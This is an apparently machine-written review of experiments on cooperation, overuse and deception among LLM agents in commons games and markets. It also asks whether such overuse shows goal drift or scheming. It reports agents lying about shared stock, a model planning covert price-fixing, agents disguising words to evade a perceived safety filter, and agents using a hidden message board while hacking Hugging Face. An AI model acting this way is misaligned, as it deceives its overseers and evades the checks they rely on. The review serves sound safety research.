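The small gain under the original rules came mainly from GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Since the goal stayed the same throughout, the improvement under the other rules is good evidence that the agents defected in response to incentives.

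Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so incentives don't explain why some worked so much better than others. With repetition or reputation, however, a player benefits from cooperating only if the others respond in the right way, so it has to trust them to do so.

A contract can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, and the other payoffs stay the same. A good mediator can also help, by acting for players who delegate their decision to it. It cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone,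 so delegating never earns less than defecting.

Contracts also moved points between players, so some players can do badly even when the total is high. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent.

### Exploiters in a market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested similar rules against exploiters. Their 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods but gain only from consuming the other two, so they have to trade. An agent can cheat by taking the goods in a trade and delivering nothing. Ng and Shen told every agent in its prompt that it owes the others no loyalty and should maximize its own total.

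Ng and Shen compared eight conditions over 200 rounds and gradually added as many as 16 exploiters that followed a fixed program. Mediation, in which software can carry out a trade for the agents, held up best. Contracts reduced trade, perhaps because agents had to propose and sign terms before trading. Costly sanctions did worst because agents left others to pay for them.

Ng and Shen then tried six versions of a prompt for exploiters run by a language model. The most effective attack on mediation cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent, but the market kept operating. They tested these exploiters only against mediation, so the other rules might have worked better or worse against them.

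Neither study has a shared stock that can run out, such as the fish in a lake, and agreements over such a stock would be harder. If a contract needs everyone's signature and each agent independently signs with a probability of 95 per cent, three agents all sign 86 per cent of the time, but fifty do so only 8 per cent of the time. An agent that refuses to sign could free-ride on the others' restraint. Somebody also has to see what each agent takes, and the users of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy reserve could not.

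Both studies also rely on software that enforces agreements honestly and at no cost. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested their own enforcement system on a simulated society of Grok agents. They found that a central enforcer protected agents only while it was honest, and that sanctions didn't change the main offender's behaviour.

### Punishment by other agents

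An agent that punishes a free-rider gives something up while the whole group benefits, so agents can also free-ride by leaving the punishment to others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a second-order dilemma.

Teo added punishment to his public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models. After seeing the contributions, an agent could pay one token to take three from another. In the human experiments he used for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the models, it lowered those contributions at all six sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

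Part of the reason may be that punishment was poorly targeted. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge doesn't explain this, because agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish in the next round. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Newer models may punish more sensibly.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with punishment, but the agents were told when to use it. Eight Llama-3-70B agents ate in groups of four that split the bill, so each had an incentive to order the expensive meal. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies. Some agents ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them, some always ordered the cheap one, and some also punished agents who ordered the expensive one. "Moralists"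 punished even those who had failed to punish. After each meal, agents could copy the strategy of an agent that earned more.

When the researchers let the model decide how much punishment cost, the agents that ordered expensive meals took over. When they fixed the cost to the offender at three or six times the cost to the punisher, that strategy died out. The experiment shows that punishment can work if it is cheap enough and some agents are committed to it. It can't show whether models would choose to punish. The researchers also ran each of the six conditions only once.

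Punishment may also have to continue to sustain cooperation. When Gupta and colleagues turned it off in a simulated fishery, cooperation declined, although their agents followed simple rules and did not run on language models.

### Reputation and the choice of partners

Reputation was the weakest remedy in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, but it worked very well in a 2025 study of multi-agent systems (MASs) by Ren, Fu and colleagues, *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty GPT-4o mini agents met in pairs. Some had generous personalities and others selfish ones. After each meeting, an agent described its partner's reputation, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay connected. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents.

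The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| What agents could use | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving scheme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little. In the energy-saving scheme, where the researchers measured its tone, about 90 per cent of it was positive, so it can't have warned agents about many free-riders.

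The freedom to drop a bad partner probably explains much of the difference from the results of Tewolde and colleagues, whose players met new partners at random. This is a guess, because Ren and colleagues didn't test reputation with random partners. Ren and colleagues' system also asked agents to assess their own reputations, which may have encouraged good behaviour by itself.

Partner choice would help less when fishers share a lake, because a fisher can refuse to trade with a greedy neighbour but both still draw on the same fish. The group needs some way to limit the neighbour's catch or expel him.

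### Laws that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, any of GovSim's five fishers can propose a law after each harvest, written as a short computer program. Software tests the program on a copy of the game and shows the agents the results, and they then decide by majority vote whether to adopt it. A law that passes runs every round. It can cap catches, impose penalties, move fish between members' accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member.

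Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, so the group needs 35. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. The study compares three lakes, with 40 runs in each condition, five for each of eight models. A run counts as a success if it lasts twelve rounds and no agent starves, even if the group has expelled one.

| Lake | Safe harvest per round when full | Success without laws | Success with laws |
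|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Tight | Falls to 32.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Too small | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The groups without laws could still talk, so the improvement at the abundant lake suggests that agents benefit from making their agreements binding. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time, or 21 per cent after correcting for the study's six comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

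At the smallest lake, 28 units is exactly enough for four agents, so expelling one member in time could save the rest. The agents did draft bills to expel members, but of the 118 that named who would go, 91 tried to expel two or more, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents named for expulsion voted in favour 6 per cent of the time, and agents who would have stayed, 18 per cent.

Two changes each raised success at the smallest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The first was to start with 100 units in the treasury, which the agents could share out by law. Ten of the eleven groups that then succeeded kept all five members. The second was to let the models reason at length, and all eleven groups that succeeded this way had expelled somebody. Longer reasoning added no fish, so the shortage alone can't explain the earlier failures.

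When one agent could pass laws on its own, success rose only to 15 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Every expulsion bill passed under this rule, but these groups enacted only about 3 laws per run, compared with nearly 11 in the groups that reasoned at length.

### What made expulsion laws pass

Expulsion laws passed far more often when they would take effect later. In the test, the eight models voted on versions of one law from an earlier run, each version setting a different time for the expulsion.

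| What the law did | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Expelled a named agent now | 8.3% |
| Expelled an agent in a later round, without naming it | 54.7% |
| Expelled an agent in a later round, and named it | 32.6% |

In a follow-up test, immediately expelling an unnamed agent got 15 per cent support, so the delay mattered more than the anonymity. Naming the agent cut support for a later expulsion by 38.6 percentage points when the voter was the one named, but by only 5.5 points when it was another agent.

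When the models were shown the full program instead of a summary, 80 per cent of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. Support for that version fell to 35.4 per cent, still well above the 4.2 per cent for the version that named somebody for immediate expulsion.

A single sentence in the prompt could change the result even more. In another test at the smallest lake, agents accepted their own expulsion in 91 per cent of votes when reminded of their duty to the community, but in 2.5 per cent when reminded to look after their own interests. Requiring evidence and a prior warning lowered support for expelling another agent by 28 points, compared with 10 points for telling voters that the expelled agent would die.

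### One agent with more power

Institutions can also make overuse worse by giving one member more power than the others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In the equal version, each can take up to $30 per round. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces how much is in the pool, truthfully or not, and the others can't check.

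The table shows how many of five runs lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the study's eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 per cent lower with a king, and 87.3 per cent lower when the king also announced the stock.

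A king who empties the pool early usually reduces his own earnings. Each agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If all four agents take $15 each, the king earns $20 per round and the pool refills. If he takes the remaining $75, he earns $25 that round and nothing afterwards. The agents knew how many rounds were left, so selfishness alone doesn't explain emptying the pool early. In the runs that survived, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round and then took a large share, as a patient selfish player would. GPT-4o-mini's groups earned $42 between them, compared with $953 for GPT-4o's.

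The title "king" doesn't seem to be the cause, since GPT-4o-mini's groups still collapsed and GPT-4o's still survived when neutral labels replaced the role names. Kings who could announce the stock gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which could lead the others to take less and leave more for the king.

The other agents had no good way to respond to the king. They couldn't talk, impose a fine or vote to remove him, and if they took less, they only left more for him to take.

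The study also compares the models with people who played the king game once, but its figures are inconsistent with the game's rules. It reports that three human players left an average of $13.41 of the $120, although they could take at most $90 between them, which would leave at least $30.

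## Is overuse of a commons evidence of goal drift or scheming?

Overuse alone is not evidence of goal drift or scheming, because miscalculation, poor coordination or the incentives can also cause it. To show goal drift, researchers need evidence that the agent pursued a goal and then permanently abandoned it. To show scheming, they need evidence that the agent had a competing aim and tried to hide it from the people in charge. No commons experiment seems to have produced either kind of evidence, though the behavior of a few agents in markets and on shared computers has come closer to meeting these standards.

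### Keeping a goal, then leaving it

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pushed it towards a different goal, such as profit, without ordering it to change.

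To measure drift, the researchers also ran each agent without any pressure. If an agent put 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies in this baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The baseline matters because an agent that picks the wrong companies even without pressure is bad at the task and hasn't drifted.

All four models drifted to some degree. When their goal was profit and the pressure favoured lower emissions, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Scores fell sharply when the instructions added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal", so some of the drift may have come from agents treating the original instruction as open to revision.

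In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit. The agents were worse at selling their old high-emission stocks than at choosing new ones. Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. Drift mostly fell when meaningless text of the same length replaced the profit-seeking rounds, but it rose as the record included more examples of the agent replying in nonsense. An agent at the lake might likewise keep taking 10 tons of fish from a shrinking population because its record is full of 10-ton catches.

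The agents that drifted didn't hide the change in their goals. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini at the end what its goal was, it usually named one that conflicted with its instructions.

Overuse of a commons counts as goal drift only if the agent has a goal that overuse violates, followed that goal earlier, and departs from it lastingly. A lasting departure is hard to observe in a commons game because one month of overuse can destroy the resource. For example, after Yuan and colleagues' river agents divided up the whole stock, nobody could tell whether they would have returned to restraint the next month.

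### A competing aim and concealment

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "scheming" narrowly, for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. An AI that games its training only to get the reward is not a schemer in this sense.

By this definition, an empty lake is almost no evidence of scheming. GovSim doesn't train the models that play it, and a schemer would have a reason to fish modestly in any game that looked like a test, because emptying the lake would be unlikely to gain researchers' trust.

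Evaluators have since adopted a broader definition. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. It lists three things that make this possible: goals the developer did not intend, consistent pursuit of them across many situations, and the AI's knowledge of its situation, including whether someone is testing it. In the same project, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* uses "covert actions" as a stand-in for scheming. These are cases where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

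Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, also define scheming as requiring both misalignment and concealment, and call either one alone "scheming-related". They found 698 incidents in transcripts that people posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026, but this total includes the scheming-related ones.

*SchemeArena* (2026) asks annotators to look for a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power, together with deliberate hiding. One of its examples is a coding agent that makes a system needlessly complicated while fixing a bug, so that people come to depend on its expertise. The guidelines also count acquiring more resources as a way of gaining power. GovSim, however, tells its agents to earn money by catching fish, so a 40-ton catch would suggest a power-seeking aim only if the agent wanted the fish for something other than that income.

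Overuse is also too common to be a useful sign. Suppose a model with no hidden aim empties the lake in 90 per cent of runs. Even if a scheming model emptied it every time, an empty lake would raise the odds of scheming by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise scheming research for similar reasons. They compare it to experiments in the 1970s that seemed to show apes using language, until closer analysis found that trainers had been prompting the signs. They argue that models make mistakes and vary at random, so researchers can't treat every departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of bad intent. Researchers also need to rule out that a model was simply following instructions. The greedy newcomer that Piatti and colleagues added to the lake fails this check, because its prompt told it to care only about money.

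### Five cases

The table applies these tests to agents from the commons and market experiments.

| Case | What the agent had to do | Did it do so earlier? | Did it hide anything from the people in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim agents that empty the lake in month one | Earn as much as possible in the long run | No | No, the simulation announces every catch |
| Agents that drain the energy reserve | Keep their own power on | Yes, while the reserve lasted | No sign of it |
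| GPT-5.6 Sol, which undercut a minimum price it had proposed | Keep its agreement with rivals | No, it broke it at once | No sign of it |
| Models trained on winning sales pitches | Be truthful | Mostly, before training | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5, which condemned price-fixing and later considered it | Respect its own objection | Yes, at first | It planned for deniability, but it is unclear towards whom |

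Curvo and colleagues describe GovSim as a balance between the agents' individual goals and a collective goal of sustainability. The researchers score sustainability, but the instructions never tell agents to conserve, so overuse isn't drift from an assigned collective goal. An agent that empties the lake in the first month is doing badly at its assigned goal of long-run income, but it hasn't replaced that goal with another.

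Sol broke a promise but kept pursuing its assigned goal of outperforming its rivals. If it never meant to keep the promise, it deceived those rivals, but that alone would not mean it deceived the company running the test. Its conduct would be closer to goal drift if its operator had told it to keep its agreements and it had done so for a while before stopping.

The sales models became less truthful in some of El and Zou's tests, but the change was between two versions of a model rather than during a long run. The experiment also didn't show that the models knew their claims were false, and they couldn't have been hiding anything unless they knew.

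Fable 5 comes closest to meeting the tests. It gave up a constraint that it had stated itself, and it considered how to disguise what it was doing. But it gave up the constraint to pursue its assigned goal, which is the reverse of goal drift, and Andon Labs could read the reasoning in which it planned the disguise. Even so, the episode is at least scheming-related under the definition used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who count a goal as misaligned if it conflicts with the intentions of either the developer or the company using the model. Anthropic, the developer, presumably doesn't want its models to fix prices, whatever a customer's prompt rewards.

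Two other cases involve deception. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, kings usually lied about how much was left in the pool, but they lied to the other players, and the rules allowed it. In the conflict on Anthropic's shared machine, some agents disguised their vocabulary to get past what they mistakenly thought was a safety filter. That is closer to hiding from the people in charge, though the agents seem to have wanted only to keep running and finish their maths problems.

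### Three readings of overuse

Piatti and colleagues attribute overuse mainly to a failure of foresight. If they are right, better models should overuse the commons less often, and newer models have done better. Some models overfished even though they could calculate the safe harvest, which weakens this explanation but isn't evidence of a hidden aim.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues see a failure of the whole system. They think a model can follow its instruction on every turn while a population of its copies causes harm, and that an evaluator who checks one reply at a time would miss the harm.

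This is a good argument for testing groups over many rounds. It is less clear that the individual agents did what they were told. Draining the reserve worsened their own service later in the run, so they also failed at their assigned task, even if no single withdrawal looks wrong. As a simple first check for concealment, researchers could compare each agent's actions with the short justifications it had to give for them.

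Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that the absence of scheming should reassure us less than it does. Many accounts of catastrophic risk concern an AI that covertly pursues the same misaligned goal wherever it is used. Anderson worries about goals that arise only in a particular situation, because many copies of a model may meet that situation at once. Bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, can affect every agent that reads it. A safety argument based on evidence that models have no consistent hidden goal would not cover such cases.

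The main example is the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They set up a hidden message board using file names, and at least one reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". Anderson acknowledges that such failures are less dangerous than coordinated scheming, and that the agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer hacking tasks, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in normal use.

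The commons experiments support part of this argument, since copies of a model often ruin a resource together with no sign of a standing hidden goal. But the copies may only share a mistake, which calls for a different remedy than deliberate cheating. Copies that misjudge how fast fish breed need a better forecast, but that forecast might help copies that are deliberately cheating to do it more effectively. Anderson recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from another family. This should help in both cases, because a different model is less likely to make the same mistake or to go wrong in the same situation.

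### Lying in a sustainability game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) looked directly for deception. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents played a game of up to 40 turns. They built clean industry, dirty industry and military force, and could attack a neighbour to steal its industry. Dirty industry used up a shared biosphere, as did any military force that clean industry didn't offset. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers also misled the agents into believing they could restore the biosphere, so overuse may come partly from false information.

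In some versions, each agent announced whether it would attack on the next turn and, if so, whom. The researchers counted an announcement as a lie if the agent then did something else.

| Type of lie | What the agent announced | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | An attack | Attacked nobody |
| Diversion | An attack on one neighbour | Attacked a different one |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked |

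By this count, 44 per cent of announcements were lies even when the prompt said nothing about lying, and Bhandary and colleagues conclude that agents deceive even without permission. When the prompt allowed lying, the share rose to 65 per cent, mostly because diversions doubled from 17 to 34 per cent.

The 44 per cent is hard to interpret, because agents can change their plans honestly. Between the announcement and the attack, the target may have built up its forces or lost its industry to somebody else. An agent that chose at random among five neighbours every turn would attack someone other than its announced target 80 per cent of the time. The agents could see their own earlier announcements, so they probably didn't forget them. But we don't know how often they would have changed a plan they had no reason to lie about. Researchers could estimate this with a control group that wrote down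 plans no other agent would see. If those agents also abandoned about 40 per cent of their plans, the 44 per cent would be little evidence of lying.

The rise to 65 per cent is better evidence of deliberate deception, since permission to lie shouldn't make honest changes of plan more common. The rise may also reflect a model acting on a suggestion in its prompt, a problem that Summerfield and colleagues warn about.

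Backstabs, the closest thing in this game to a broken agreement, made up only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of all announcements, including threats. Bhandary and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents avoid outright betrayal, but the figure doesn't measure how often they broke promises. If only one announcement in twenty promised peace, a backstab rate of 2 per cent would mean that agents broke 40 per cent of their promises.

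Even if every mismatch was a deliberate lie, the study wouldn't show scheming. Misleading a rival about an attack helps an agent do well in a war game, so an agent could do it without a competing aim. The lies would have been told to other agents, while the researchers recorded every announcement and attack. The researchers also didn't examine the agents' reasoning, which might have shown what the agents intended.

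Lying wasn't associated with overuse either. When the prompt allowed lies, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 46 per cent. Among agents that could see how truthful their neighbours had been, it rose from 54 to 61 per cent. In another test, the researchers told agents how much of the biosphere remained. In the game with the larger starting biosphere, this information increased depletion, contrary to the abstract, and the share left at the end fell from 73 to 57 per cent. The agents may have used more because they could see that plenty was left.

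### What would count as evidence

To test for goal drift at the lake, researchers should first give the agents an explicit duty to conserve, such as limiting the group's catch to half the stock, and check that they follow it for, say, twenty months. They would then apply pressure, perhaps with messages about a neighbouring village that earns more, and later remove the pressure and restock the lake. Agents that kept overfishing afterwards would have drifted, while agents that returned to the limit would only have given in temporarily.

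The prompt shouldn't also ask for the highest possible income, because an agent with two conflicting instructions may waver between them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. It wouldn't be alarming if the model sometimes recommended the second.

Agents can't hide their catches if the simulation announces every one. To test for concealment, researchers could instead have each agent report its own catch to a human manager, and tell the agents in advance which months the manager will audit. Careless errors should be about as common in audited months as in others, and should include both overstatements and understatements. If agents understated their catches mainly in months without an audit, they would probably be hiding part of what they caught.

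Private reasoning could provide stronger evidence. An agent that takes 25 tons may have miscalculated, but not if it wrote in its notes that it would report 10 to keep the manager from cutting its quota. A lack of such notes proves much less. Summerfield and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about how closely written reasoning reflects the way a model reaches its answer. Apollo Research found that this reasoning can run to many pages and use odd terms that are hard to interpret.

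Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research showed that reasoning about being evaluated made OpenAI's o3 less likely to act covertly. Training against covert actions cut their rate in o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but the model then mentioned being evaluated about twice as often, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test. A scenario with a lake, five fishermen and a mayor is easy to recognise as a game. Monitoring agents' use of a real computing quota without telling them would give their operator better evidence of what they do when they think nobody is watching.

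Even an agent that hides its catch may only be trying to earn the income it was told to earn. To show that it has a competing aim, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same thing in very different tasks, for example by hoarding fish, computing time and money when its instructions reward none of them. Apollo Research found no models proactively pursuing long-term misaligned goals in 2025, and described their covert behaviour as mostly reactive to the situation. In October 2026 it reported that a newer model, GLM-5.3, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense would have to reason this way, but a model can do so without wanting power, and no lake game tests for such reasoning.
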